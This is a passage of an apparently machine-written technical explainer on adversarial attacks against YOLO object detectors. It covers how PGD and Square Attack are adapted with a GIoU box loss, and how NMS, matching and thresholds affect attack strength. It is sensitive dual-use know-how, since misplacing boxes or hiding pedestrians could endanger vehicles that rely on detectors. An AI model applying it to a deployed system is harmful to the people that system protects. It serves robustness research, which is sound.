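# Square Attack and PGD against object detectors with a GIoU loss, and how their strength against YOLO networks is judged

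## What does it mean to attack an object detector?

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label ("car", "person") and a confidence score. Developers use detectors in autonomous vehicles, robots and surveillance systems, which need to both identify and locate objects. An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the image, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the list wrong. For example, the detector may miss a pedestrian, label a stop sign as an umbrella, or put a car's box in the wrong place.

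Researchers first developed attacks of this kind against image classifiers, networks that give one label to a whole image. Two well-known examples are projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the network's gradients towards a harmful change, and Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients. Both need adapting for detectors, because a detector's output has more parts than a single label and goes through more processing.

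### Candidates, and what removes them

A detector produces a long list of candidates before any filtering. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes each candidate by the centre, width and height of its box, an objectness score between 0 and 1 (the probability that the box holds a real object of any kind), and one probability per class. The confidence of the box is its objectness times its highest class probability. Some newer networks have no objectness score, only one score per class.

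YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a family of fast detectors that compute all their candidates in a single pass over the image. The first version (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, *You Only Look Once*, 2015) divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, so it always produces 98 boxes. The cell containing an object's centre is responsible for detecting that object. Later versions produce many more candidates. YOLOv3 uses three grids, of 13, 26 and 52 cells a side, with three boxes per cell, for a total of 10,647 (Wang, Li and colleagues, *Daedalus*, 2019). For YOLO26, a 2026 version, its developer Ultralytics documents 8,400 candidates for a 640 × 640 pixel image.

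Most of these boxes lie on background, and many of the rest lie on the same few objects. The duplicates come from training. *YOLOv10* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that YOLO networks usually learn with one-to-many assignment, in which the training procedure marks several candidates as correct for each true object. This gives the network a richer signal but also teaches it to predict several boxes per object. The extra boxes would ruin the result if they were kept, because every box on an object after the first correct one is a false positive, as *Soft-NMS* (2017) points out.

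Two filters deal with this. A confidence threshold removes all boxes that score below a set value. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then processes the remaining boxes one class at a time. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the boxes that are left.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two boxes overlap. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels start in the same position and one shifts 50 pixels to the right, they share 5,000 square pixels and cover 15,000, so their IoU is 1/3. With a shift of 20 pixels, it is 2/3. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. The same shift lowers the IoU more for smaller boxes. A shift of 20 pixels leaves two boxes of 20 × 20 pixels with no overlap.

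The clean-up thresholds affect the accuracy score. In *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection*, Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2023) varied them for YOLOv8 on COCO, a standard collection of test photographs. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.001 to 0.05 lowered the score from 52.9 to 51.2, and lowering the IoU threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 reduced it from 52.8 to 52.1. These differences on clean images are small, but on an attacked image the thresholds can determine whether the attack counts as a success. If an attack pushes a box's confidence down to 0.1, a threshold of 0.05 keeps the box and a threshold of 0.25 removes it, so an attack result is hard to interpret without the thresholds.

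Some recent YOLO versions can do without NMS. YOLOv10 has a second output branch, or head, trained with exactly one candidate per object marked as correct. After training, the network drops the one-to-many head and uses only this one-to-one head. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adopts the two-head design and makes NMS-free detection a main selling point. But according to the current Ultralytics documentation, YOLO26 runs the one-to-many head with NMS by default, because it scores 0.6 to 0.8 points higher on COCO. Users have to select the NMS-free head, which returns up to 300 boxes. An attack on YOLO26 could therefore target either of two rather different pipelines.

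### How accurate is a detector?

The usual accuracy score is mean average precision (mAP). Under mAP, a predicted box is correct if its label matches a true object and its IoU with that object's true box reaches a threshold, often 0.5.

Suppose a test set contains two dogs and the detector returns three "dog" boxes. In order of confidence, the first box is correct, the second lies on a bush, and the third is correct. Precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) is 1 after the first box, when one dog has been found, and 2/3 after the third, when both have been found. Averaging precision over evenly spaced levels of recall (the share of the dogs found) gives an average precision of about 0.83. If the average precision for "cat" in the same test is 0.50, the mean over the two classes is about 0.67.

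The term mAP is used in two ways. Chow and colleagues use it for the mean over classes, as in the example. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a mean that is also taken over several IoU thresholds, and uses "AP" with a number for the score at one fixed threshold (AP50 for an IoU of 0.5). The difference matters for attacks that move boxes. If an attack shifts a box by 20 pixels along its 100-pixel side, the IoU falls to 2/3. The box is still correct under AP50 but wrong at a threshold of 0.75, so the attack lowers the mAP averaged over thresholds and leaves AP50 unchanged.

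### The perturbation and its budget

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, write the attacker's task as a maximisation:

max L(x + δ, θ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, δ the perturbation the attacker adds to it, θ the network's weights, y the true boxes and labels, and L a loss that grows as the output gets worse. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make.

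The symbol ∞ stands for the L-infinity norm, which measures only the largest single change. Under a budget of 8/255, each colour channel of each pixel may change by at most 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, and all of them may change at once. On a scale from 0 to 1 this is about 0.031, the value *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used in its attacks on YOLOv3. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The attacker can spread the perturbation thinly or concentrate it in one place. A colour image of 640 × 640 pixels has about 1.2 million values, and changing every one of them by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 35. Turning about 400 pixels from black to white and leaving the rest alone gives the same L2 length, so a budget is hard to interpret unless its norm is stated.

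The damage comes from the pattern of the perturbation rather than its size. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, attacked Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. On one version of the network, their perturbations cut mAP from 69.1 to 5.9. When they randomly shuffled the same perturbations before adding them, mAP was 68.7. A detector that tolerates random noise may therefore still fail completely under an attack of the same strength.

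### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through it, as PGD requires. In a query attack, such as Square Attack, the attacker submits images and reads the boxes and scores that come back. If the detector returns only its final list of boxes, the attacker can't see the thousands of candidates it was selected from, so it is harder to tell whether the attack is making progress. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on their own model and uses it against the victim model, hoping that the two share weaknesses. Mixed cases are often called "grey-box". For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the weights.

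These categories can overlap in practice. For the *Daedalus* study, Wang and colleagues examined 1,696 object-detection projects on GitHub and found that 1,561 used one of seven models, many with the same pretrained weights. Someone who attacks such a project without access to its model, using a perturbation made on a public YOLOv3, may already have the exact weights it uses. The count is from 2019 and covers public code, so it is weak evidence about commercial systems today. Winter and colleagues found that modern attacks transfer poorly to detectors built on transformers, rather than on the convolutional networks that most YOLO versions use.

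### Four ways for the list to go wrong

An attack can make an object vanish from the output, so that no box on it survives the filters. It can change the object's class and leave the box in place. In one example from Chow and colleagues, a stop sign is labelled an umbrella while a person in the same picture keeps the right label. An attack can also move, shrink or enlarge the box without changing its label, or it can fabricate objects. *Daedalus* fabricates objects by shrinking the candidate boxes until they no longer overlap, so NMS does not delete them. Wang and colleagues report that 99.9% of the boxes in the final output were false. Many attacks are not designed for a particular outcome, and any mixture counts as success.

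The scoring rules do not always preserve these distinctions. If an attack moves a box until its IoU with the object is 1/3, AP50 counts the box as a false positive and the object as missed, just as if the attack had erased the object and invented another one beside it. A loss based on generalized IoU (GIoU), which extends IoU to also distinguish between boxes that do not touch, targets displacement most directly.

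Winter and colleagues note that the success of an attack on a classifier is "a binary outcome", because the label is either wrong or right. Attacks on a detector have no such single test of success. In a street scene with ten cars, one attack might make the detector miss a car, another might make it report an eleventh that isn't there, and a third might shift every box by a fifth of its width. Which of these counts as a failure depends on what the detector is for. Missing a pedestrian is the obvious worry for a vehicle, while false detections are a problem for a system that counts stock in a warehouse.

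A single accuracy figure also does not show which kind of error an attack caused. In the *TOG* experiments, Chow and colleagues ran separate vanishing, fabrication and mislabeling attacks on a YOLOv3 network with an mAP of 83.4 on the 20-class PASCAL VOC test set. The scores fell to 0.3, 1.4 and 1.7 respectively. All three are near zero, although missing objects, phantom objects and wrong labels would cause quite different accidents. Researchers have responded with several competing measures of attack strength. The attacker has to choose which kind of error to pursue before the attack starts, because the loss L has to reward a particular outcome.

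### The box behind the box

NMS adds a complication that has no counterpart in classification. A detector might produce three nearly identical candidate boxes on one dog, with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. NMS keeps the first and deletes the other two, so the user sees one box. If an attack pushes the first candidate down to 0.10, below the confidence threshold, that candidate no longer suppresses the second, and the user sees a box with confidence 0.85 in almost the same place. The attack succeeded on the box it targeted but barely changed the output.

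Xie and colleagues had a similar problem with Faster R-CNN. When they attacked only the regions that the network had proposed on the clean image, the perturbed image could produce new proposals, which the network might still classify correctly. They therefore raised the IoU threshold of NMS in the proposal stage from 0.70 to 0.90 while computing the attack, which kept about 3,000 proposals per image instead of about 300, and attacked all of them. The attack grew stronger as they included more proposals. These numbers come from a two-stage detector, but the reasoning also applies to YOLO, because its candidates are just as crowded around an object.

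*You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021), a study of adversarial patches, reports that it was harder to find a good patch position when the attack targeted either the top-scoring box alone or all boxes equally. If only the top-scoring box is attacked, the target keeps changing, because another box takes the lead as soon as the first one weakens. An attack on all boxes equally puts much of its effort into boxes that fit the object badly to begin with.

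NMS can also work in the attacker's favour. It relies on the best-placed box having the highest score. If a badly placed box scores higher, NMS can delete the good one, and *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) lists this among the reasons why detectors miss objects. The study is about ordinary errors, but an attacker could cause this one deliberately by raising the score of a badly placed box above that of the correct box, provided the two overlap enough for NMS to treat them as duplicates. The correct box would not have to lose any confidence.

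It is less clear how much of this applies to the NMS-free versions. A one-to-one head learns to give a high score to only one candidate per object, so a clean image should produce fewer high-scoring duplicates. That training does not guarantee that the other candidates' scores stay low once a perturbation has suppressed the top one. The Faster R-CNN work (2017) and the patch study (2021) both predate YOLOv10.

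## What does a GIoU loss on same-class boxes ask the attack to do?

An attack that aims to misplace boxes needs a measure that grows as a predicted box moves away from its object, and the GIoU loss is one. *Generalized Intersection over Union* (Rezatofighi, Tsoi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it to train detectors to place their boxes accurately. The attacker uses the same formula to make the fit worse.

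### The formula and why training needed it

Many detectors used to be trained to minimize the distance between predicted and true box coordinates, while benchmarks scored them by IoU. Boxes with the same coordinate distance can have different IoUs. In an example from Rezatofighi and colleagues, three predicted boxes have the same Euclidean distance from the true box in corner coordinates (8.41), but their IoUs are 0.26, 0.49 and 0.65. Training on 1 − IoU would remove this mismatch. However, IoU is 0 for separate boxes no matter how far apart they are, so the gradient is also zero and doesn't indicate which way to move the predicted box.

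GIoU adds a term for the empty space between the boxes. If A is the predicted box, B the true box and C the smallest rectangle that contains both, then

GIoU = IoU − (area of C that neither A nor B covers) / (area of C)

GIoU is 1 only when the boxes coincide, and it approaches −1 as the empty space in the smallest box enclosing both grows much larger than the boxes themselves. It never exceeds IoU and, like IoU, does not change if the whole picture is enlarged. The training loss is 1 − GIoU, which lies between 0 and 2.

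Take a true box with corners at (0,0) and (10,10). A prediction at (2,0)–(12,10) shares 80 square pixels with it, and together they cover 120, so the IoU is 0.667. The enclosing rectangle also has an area of 120, which leaves no empty space, so GIoU is 0.667 as well. A prediction at (12,0)–(22,10) misses the true box by two pixels, so its IoU is 0. The enclosing rectangle has an area of 220, of which 20 is empty, so GIoU is −0.091. For a prediction at (30,0)–(40,10), IoU is still 0, but half of the enclosing rectangle is empty and GIoU falls to −0.5.

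For two equal squares of width w, one shifted sideways by a distance s, GIoU is (w − s)/(w + s), whether or not the squares overlap. *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime* (2023) derives the statistical distribution of GIoU for this arrangement, and its result contains the same relation. The effect of each additional pixel of shift shrinks quickly as the shift grows. For a 10-pixel box, the first pixel lowers GIoU by 0.18, but increasing the shift from 30 to 31 pixels lowers it by only 0.012.

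### Turning the loss into an attack

The attacker keeps the network fixed, changes the image, and maximises what training minimised:

max Σ (1 − GIoU(predicted box, true box)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The sum is over matched boxes, which are pairs of a predicted box and a true box with the same class. As before, δ is the perturbation and ε is its budget.

While the boxes overlap, the attack can raise this sum by shifting, shrinking or enlarging the predicted box. Once they are separate, the loss for a pair is 2 minus the share of the enclosing rectangle that the boxes cover, and the attack can raise it by moving the predicted box further away or by shrinking it. In the example with the two-pixel gap, cutting the predicted box down to its far half raises the loss from 1.09 to 1.32 without moving the box's far edge.

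### Which boxes to compare

GIoU compares one box with another, but an image may contain ten cars and the detector may return twelve boxes. The attacker therefore needs a rule for pairing boxes with cars, and that rule affects which changes to the output count as progress.

Pairing only boxes of the same class follows mAP, which also requires the labels to match. It also saves computation. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) pairs boxes by class for that reason, but it uses plain IoU and a score term.

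Within a class, the attacker can pair each true box with the prediction that overlaps it best, or sum over all pairs. Summing over all pairs works badly with GIoU. Suppose two cars stand at (0,0)–(10,10) and (30,0)–(40,10) and the detector places a perfect box on each. The two correct pairs add nothing to the loss, but the two crossed pairs, each with a GIoU of −0.5, add 1.5 each, so the loss is 3 before any attack. If the detector then adds a false car box at (−30,0)–(−20,10), the loss rises to about 6.2, even though both real cars still have perfect boxes. An attack on this sum could make most of its gains by adding false objects far from the real ones, which may be what the attacker wants, rather than by displacing the correct boxes.

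The problem does not arise with plain IoU, because crossed pairs that do not overlap contribute zero. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) uses an all-pairs sum of IoU to assess its attacks after they have run. It separately reports the ratio of the number of boxes to the number on the clean video. A ratio of 0 means that every box has disappeared, and a ratio above 1 means that the attack has added boxes.

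Pairing by best overlap has a different weakness. If the attacker chooses among the raw candidates, before the confidence filter, the box with the highest IoU may have an objectness score so low that the detector would have discarded it anyway. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier patch attacks that relied on the maximum IoU. It describes one earlier method, Depatch, that chooses its box by a weighted sum of objectness and IoU but then lowers only the objectness.

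IoU can also be the wrong measure for selecting boxes. *TACO* (2024), which designs camouflage for trucks, selects predictions by "intersection over prediction", the share of the predicted box that lies on the truck. A small box around the cab lies entirely on the truck but has a low IoU with it. An attacker who wants to hide the truck has to suppress that box too, but selecting only the box with the highest IoU would leave it out.

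The attacker also has to choose which boxes count as "true". Human labels are the obvious choice, and mAP uses them, but in practice an attacker rarely has them. For this reason, *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (2021) measures its loss against the detector's output on the unperturbed input. *Phantom Sponges* (2022) also takes its reference boxes from the clean image, so it can use unlabelled images.

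True labels and clean predictions lead to different attacks when the detector makes mistakes on the clean image. If the detector already misses a person, true labels give the attack a pair that it cannot make worse. If it reports a person where there is only a bush, clean predictions include that false detection, and the attack is rewarded for moving or removing it, which could raise mAP. With clean predictions, the loss also starts at exactly 0, its minimum, where the gradient gives no useful direction. A gradient attack therefore needs a small random change to the image before its first step.

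### When a box disappears

A sum over matched boxes has a more serious flaw, which is that the loss can fall when the attack removes a detection. Suppose the detector places a box on each of two cars, both with a GIoU of 0.9. Each pair contributes 0.1, so the loss is 0.2. If the attack suppresses one box completely, only one pair is left and the loss falls to 0.1. A search that keeps only the changes that raise the loss would reject this change, even though it erased a car. Averaging over the matches does not help, since the average is 0.1 before and after.

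The remedy is to charge a fixed amount for every true box that has no match:

loss = Σ (1 − GIoU) over matched boxes + 2 × (number of unmatched true boxes)

The loss in the example now rises from 0.2 to 2.1. The penalty for a missing box is 2, the upper limit of 1 − GIoU, so a displaced box can never add more to the loss than a missing one. If the detector labels the car a truck, the car has no same-class match, and the loss includes the same penalty.

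An attacker might instead minimise the plain sum of GIoU, without the "1 −". This is the same problem when the number of pairs is fixed, but here the number can change. In the example, the sum of GIoU falls from 1.8 to 0.9 when the box disappears, which correctly counts as progress. Minimising this sum is equivalent to maximising the original loss with 1 added for each missing box. Pushing a box to a GIoU of −0.5 therefore counts for more than erasing it.

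Which loss to assign to an erased box depends on the goal. If the attacker only wants to lower AP50, a loss of 2 somewhat overrates erasure, because a displaced box adds a false positive to the missed object. A loss of 2 is the more natural choice if the concern is a vehicle failing to detect a pedestrian.

The result also depends on whether one prediction can be matched to several true boxes. The figures above assume that it cannot. If it can, the car that lost its box is matched to the prediction on the other car. If the positions of two 10-pixel cars are 30 pixels apart, that pair contributes about 1.5 and the loss rises to about 1.6 without any penalty for the lost box. But if the cars are directly side by side, their boxes touch, the GIoU is about 0 and the loss reaches only about 1.1. The reward for erasing a car would then depend on where the other cars are. One-to-one matching with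 an explicit penalty avoids this.

Requiring a minimum overlap for matching creates another problem. Suppose two boxes are matched only if their IoU is above 0.5. Without a penalty for unmatched boxes, the loss for a pair grows as the predicted box moves away, then drops to zero just as the box becomes wrong under AP50. With the penalty, the loss jumps from about 0.5 to 2 at that point. Either way, the loss never uses the negative range of GIoU, because each pair is dropped before its boxes separate.

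The penalty is a constant, so it has no gradient and gives PGD no direction for making a box disappear. Square Attack can still use the jump in the loss, because it only compares the loss before and after a change.

A white-box attacker can avoid the problem by working with the raw candidates. Winter and colleagues define the localisation part of a detector's loss over the unfiltered candidates that training has matched to true objects. These candidates stay in the sum however low their confidence falls, but the attack may use part of its budget to move boxes that never reach the final list.

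### Confidence and class

GIoU depends only on the coordinates of the two boxes. The function in Facebook's *Source code for fvcore.nn.giou_loss*, a widely used implementation, takes two lists of box corners as its data and has no input for a confidence score or a class. If an attack shifts a box until its IoU with the car is 0.4, the detector may still label the box "car" with a confidence of 0.95. The loss would be the same if the confidence were 0.30.

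Confidence and class can still change as a side effect, because the network computes coordinates and scores from largely the same internal features. *TACO* added an IoU term to a loss on class confidence and found that lowering the overlap helped to lower the confidence further. This is encouraging for a box loss, but *TACO* optimised the texture of a truck rather than a small perturbation of a whole image, and it used the IoU term to support a confidence loss, not to replace it.

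Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, give a reason to expect less from an attack that uses only a box loss. They attacked a street image separately with YOLOv4's localisation, classification and objectness losses and plotted the attacked images in two dimensions. The localisation and classification images formed separate groups, and the objectness group partly overlapped both. Choi and Tian conclude that an attack on localisation is unlikely to affect classification as well, and vice versa. The plot is weak evidence because it reduces images with a huge number of dimensions to two and shows a single example, which they describe as typical. They also concede that the gap between the groups does not rule out an attack that affects both.

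The attack may change confidence and class indirectly, but false objects can have no effect on the loss at all. Under best-overlap pairing, a false car in an empty part of the road matches no true box and adds nothing to the loss. *Phantom Sponges* floods the detector with false objects to slow down NMS, and it includes a term that keeps the original detections in place by maximising their IoU with the boxes on the clean image. The better that term works, the closer the GIoU loss stays to zero, so the attack would look like a near-total failure if judged by this loss.

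### Does the signal for separate boxes help an attacker?

GIoU is useful in training because it still gives a gradient when the boxes do not overlap, and an untrained network often puts its boxes in the wrong place. An attacker, by contrast, usually starts with a trained detector whose boxes already fit their objects well.

When a predicted box moves sideways from an equal-sized box around the object, the IoU falls below 0.5 once the shift exceeds a third of the box's width. A box 10 pixels wide is therefore wrong under AP50 after a shift of about 3.4 pixels, but it still overlaps the object until the shift reaches 10. Up to that point, GIoU equals IoU for this kind of movement because its extra term is zero. The COCO benchmark averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and the boxes still overlap at all of them. Rezatofighi and colleagues observe that GIoU can change more steeply than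 IoU when the overlap is low, at an IoU of 0.2 or less, but a box with that little overlap already fails every COCO threshold.

This loss can lead the attack to waste effort. Pushing a box from 12 to 30 pixels away raises the loss by 0.41 without changing AP50. Pushing a second, untouched box by 3.4 pixels raises the loss by 0.51 and produces another miss. The second push raises the loss only slightly more, so the attack may keep pushing the first box if it is easier to move. An attacker who cares about AP50 could cap the loss for each pair once its IoU is safely below 0.5.

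GIoU should help when the attacker wants a box to leave its object entirely, because it still rewards moving the box away after the overlap is gone. A later step of the attack can also move a displaced box back towards the object, which GIoU penalises immediately, whereas plain IoU stays flat until the boxes overlap again. This matters most for small objects, whose boxes separate soonest. But for an ordinary attack on large, well-placed boxes, the geometry gives little reason to expect GIoU to beat IoU under AP50.

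GIoU differs from IoU for some overlapping boxes. If a 10-by-10-pixel box shifts diagonally by 5 pixels in each direction, two corners of the enclosing rectangle are empty, so the IoU is 0.14 but the GIoU is −0.08. An attack on GIoU therefore gains more from diagonal shifts than an attack on IoU would, although AP50 already counts this box as wrong because its IoU is below 0.5.

### IoU, GIoU and CIoU

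Complete IoU (CIoU) is a later training loss that responds to movement even while the boxes overlap. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-IoU Loss*, introduced it after finding that GIoU often trains slowly. When one box lies inside the other, the enclosing rectangle has no empty space and GIoU equals IoU. For boxes side by side or one above the other, the difference is often small. Their loss is

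CIoU loss = 1 − IoU + ρ²/c² + αv

Here ρ is the distance between the centres of the two boxes and c is the diagonal of the enclosing rectangle. The term v measures the difference in aspect ratio, and α is a weight that grows as the overlap improves. Without the last term, the formula is the Distance-IoU (DIoU) loss.

The table applies the three losses to the true box (0,0)–(10,10). A higher value means more progress for the attacker.

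| Predicted box | Change | 1 − IoU | 1 − GIoU | CIoU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0)–(12,10) | 2 pixels sideways | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| (5,5)–(15,15) | 5 pixels diagonally | 0.857 | 1.079 | 0.968 |
| (0,0)–(5,5) | shrunk into a corner | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.813 |
| (0,2.5)–(10,7.5) | half the height | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| (12,0)–(22,10) | 12 pixels sideways | 1.000 | 1.091 | 1.247 |
| (30,0)–(40,10) | 30 pixels sideways | 1.000 | 1.500 | 1.529 |

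At small shifts, the CIoU loss rises slightly faster than the GIoU loss. Moving a box from a shift of 2 pixels to 3 raises both the IoU and GIoU losses by 0.128 and the CIoU loss by 0.145. Once the boxes separate, the GIoU loss rises faster, and a move from 12 to 13 pixels adds 0.040 under GIoU and 0.022 under CIoU. CIoU's aspect-ratio term has little effect in the overlapping cases, but it can push the loss above 2 when boxes are far apart. An attacker who switches to CIoU would therefore have to raise the penalty for missing boxes so that they still receive the highest loss.

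Zheng and colleagues tested the losses in a simulation with 1,715,000 combinations of starting box and target, and GIoU left large errors for boxes directly beside, above or below the target. This does not show that CIoU makes a stronger attack, because the simulated boxes moved freely towards their targets, many from a distance. In an attack, the boxes start on their targets and move away, and only as far as a small change in the pixels can shift the network's predictions.

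Box losses vary between detectors. The original YOLOv3 used squared error on the coordinates, which Rezatofighi and colleagues replaced with GIoU in their experiments. YOLOv4 uses CIoU, as Choi and Tian describe. Guo, Liu and Weng (2023), in *A Novel Multi to Single Module for Small Object Detection*, write that YOLOv5 adopted GIoU, but they mention it only in passing, so it is weak evidence for any particular release. Users also change the loss. Subedi (2024), in *Improving Generalization Performance of YOLOv8 for Camera Trap Object Detection*, gave YOLOv8 another variant, Wise-IoU, to help it recognise wildlife in new places. The name of a YOLO version therefore does not always identify the box loss used to train the network. DETR-family detectors, which are built on transformers, usually train with GIoU plus a direct penalty on coordinate errors.

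The attacker can use a different loss from the one used in training. GIoU needs only the predicted corners, so it works just as well on a YOLO network trained with CIoU. Reusing the training loss is mainly a convenience, because the code that pairs candidates with true boxes and computes gradients already exists. On a DETR-type detector, that code includes a GIoU term. On YOLOv4, the attacker would have to replace CIoU with GIoU, and the two losses differ by only a few hundredths for a well-placed box that moves sideways.

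## How is PGD run against a detector with this loss?

Projected gradient descent raises the loss by changing the image in many small steps, and after each step it pulls the image back inside the perturbation budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step for image classifiers as

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L) )

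Here x_t is the image after t steps, ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and α is the step size. The projection Π returns the closest image inside the budget. For an L-infinity budget, it clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value, and a second clip keeps it between 0 and 255.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 120, the budget is 8, the step size is 2 and the gradient stays positive. The first four steps raise the value to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection brings it back to 128. If the gradient turned negative after the fourth step, the fifth step would take the value to 126.

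The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is PGD with a single step, where α equals ε, so it moves the same pixel from 120 to 128 at once. It uses only the gradient at the original image, so it works well when the loss is close to linear over the whole budget. PGD with more steps recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can change direction.

An L-infinity step uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full step. Doubling the GIoU loss, or averaging it over boxes instead of summing, therefore doesn't change the step. Under an L2 budget, the attack rescales the gradient to a fixed length and steps along it, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it exceeds the budget. *LipSSD* (2026), which tests a detector designed to resist L2 perturbations, runs PGD with an L2 budget for 40 iterations.

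### One iteration on a detector

Take a YOLO network with 8,400 candidates and a street image with two cars. One iteration goes as follows.

1. The network processes the current image and returns the 8,400 candidates, each with a box and scores.
2. The attack selects the candidates it will try to move, for example the ten best for each car.
3. It matches each selected candidate to a true box of the same class.
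4. It computes 1 − GIoU for each matched pair and adds up the results.
5. Backpropagation carries the gradient of this sum from the box corners back through the network to the pixels.
6. Every pixel value moves by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
7. The projection brings the image back inside the budget.

The next iteration runs the network on the new image and repeats the matching, because the boxes have moved and some may have changed class.

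In step 5, the gradient for a pixel is a sum over the matched boxes. Each box contributes the slope of the GIoU loss with respect to the box's position, multiplied by the pixel's effect on that position. This slope shrinks as the box moves farther. For a 10-pixel box, it is 0.139 per pixel after a sideways move of 2 pixels and 0.0125 after a move of 30. If a pixel affects two such boxes equally but their contributions have opposite signs, the gradient takes the sign of the contribution from the box that has moved less.

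Small boxes also get more weight. At a shift of 2 pixels, the slope for a 100-pixel box is 0.019, about a seventh of the slope for the 10-pixel box. The attack doesn't necessarily favour small objects overall, since the same perturbation may move a large box by more pixels.

### Where the gradient breaks

The network computes its boxes and scores with operations that have gradients almost everywhere. The two filters that follow, the confidence threshold and NMS, either keep or drop each box. Backpropagation can pass through the coordinates of a surviving box, but it gives no information about how close that box came to being dropped.

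At a confidence threshold of 0.25, a well-placed box with a confidence of 0.26 would disappear from the output if its confidence dropped by 0.02. But the gradient of the GIoU loss only indicates how to move the box's corners.

An attacker who wants PGD to lower confidence as well has to include the confidence score in the loss, for example by minimising confidence times GIoU, summed over the pairs. While GIoU is positive, lowering either factor lowers the loss. Once the box has left its object and GIoU is negative, the loss falls as confidence rises, so the attack starts to raise the displaced box's confidence. This can help an attacker who wants to reduce AP50, because a confident false box does more harm than a weak one, but it hinders an attacker who wants the object to go undetected.

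Matching is also discrete. If the attack matches each true box to the prediction that overlaps it most, a small change in the image can switch the match to another prediction. The gradient then changes abruptly because it is computed from a different predicted box. Detector training has the same problem, and treats the matches as fixed while computing the gradient. PGD does the same within each step.

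### Candidates before NMS or final boxes?

The attacker can compute the loss on the final boxes or on the raw candidates. The final boxes are few, and they are what the detector's user sees. For example, *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (2023) measures how far a box has moved using only the detected box that has the highest IoU with the initial box.

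NMS complicates the attack because moving a box can bring back duplicates that NMS had deleted, even if no confidence changes. Suppose two candidates lie exactly on a car 100 pixels wide, with confidences of 0.90 and 0.85, and NMS deletes boxes that overlap a better one with an IoU above 0.5. At first only the 0.90 box survives. The attack moves it sideways, and the loss rises towards 0.5. After 34 pixels, its IoU with the duplicate drops below 0.5, so NMS keeps both boxes. The car's best match is now the 0.85 box, and the loss drops to about zero. The gradient now comes from this second box, and the first no longer affects the loss.

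The second box would probably have moved somewhat too, because neighbouring candidates depend on largely the same image features, but only as a side effect of the attack. If both candidates are in the loss from the start, PGD uses the gradient to search for a change that moves them together.

Attacks on raw candidates are common for this reason and because the training code already computes losses there. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, explain that training removes NMS and applies the classification and localisation losses directly to the network's outputs. They also measured the effect of attacks on boxes before NMS, using SSD, a one-stage detector that starts from preset template boxes. They selected the candidates whose templates overlapped a true box with an IoU above 0.5. The templates do not depend on the image, so an attack can't change which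 candidates are selected. On this set, a one-step attack on the localisation loss lowered classification accuracy as well as IoU. This gives some support to the idea that a box-only loss also damages labels, though it seems to conflict with the separate groups that Choi and Tian later found for YOLOv4.

If the attack uses all the raw candidates, however, an object with many can dominate the gradient while the attack neglects one with few. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) therefore selects the same number of candidates for each true box: the five with the highest IoU and the five with the highest class scores. The second group covers confident boxes that fit badly, for example when something hides part of the object.

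On Faster R-CNN, their attack started from an average of 34 candidates per image and reduced AP50 from 51.0 to 1.5. PGD on the box outputs of 2,000 candidates reduced it to 2.4. A small, balanced selection of candidates can evidently be enough. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the selection, because their attack also used three losses, a different optimiser and a soft limit on the perturbation. Selecting candidates is also slow on one-stage detectors, because the attack has to search thousands of them in every iteration. Against the one-stage detector RepPoints, their attack took 21.3 seconds per image, while the vanishing attack from *TOG* took 2.9.

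An attack on raw candidates can miss ways to exploit NMS. Winter and colleagues describe ShiftAttack, which raises the confidence of badly placed candidates until they replace the well-placed ones during NMS. A pure GIoU loss cannot reward this change because it does not include confidence scores.

When attacking a YOLO network with the GIoU loss, it is usually better to compute the gradient on selected raw candidates and judge progress on the final boxes. On YOLO26, the attacker also has to choose the right head, because an attack computed through the one-to-many head may do less damage to a system that runs the NMS-free head. Even the NMS-free head still discards boxes by confidence, which is a discrete step.

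### Keeping hold of the same boxes

In a YOLO network, each candidate belongs to a fixed place in a grid. The attacker can run the network once on the clean image, match each car with the candidates that lie on it, and keep those pairs for the whole attack. The loss then always covers the same boxes, so its values at different steps are comparable. But a neighbouring candidate outside the set can detect the car instead.

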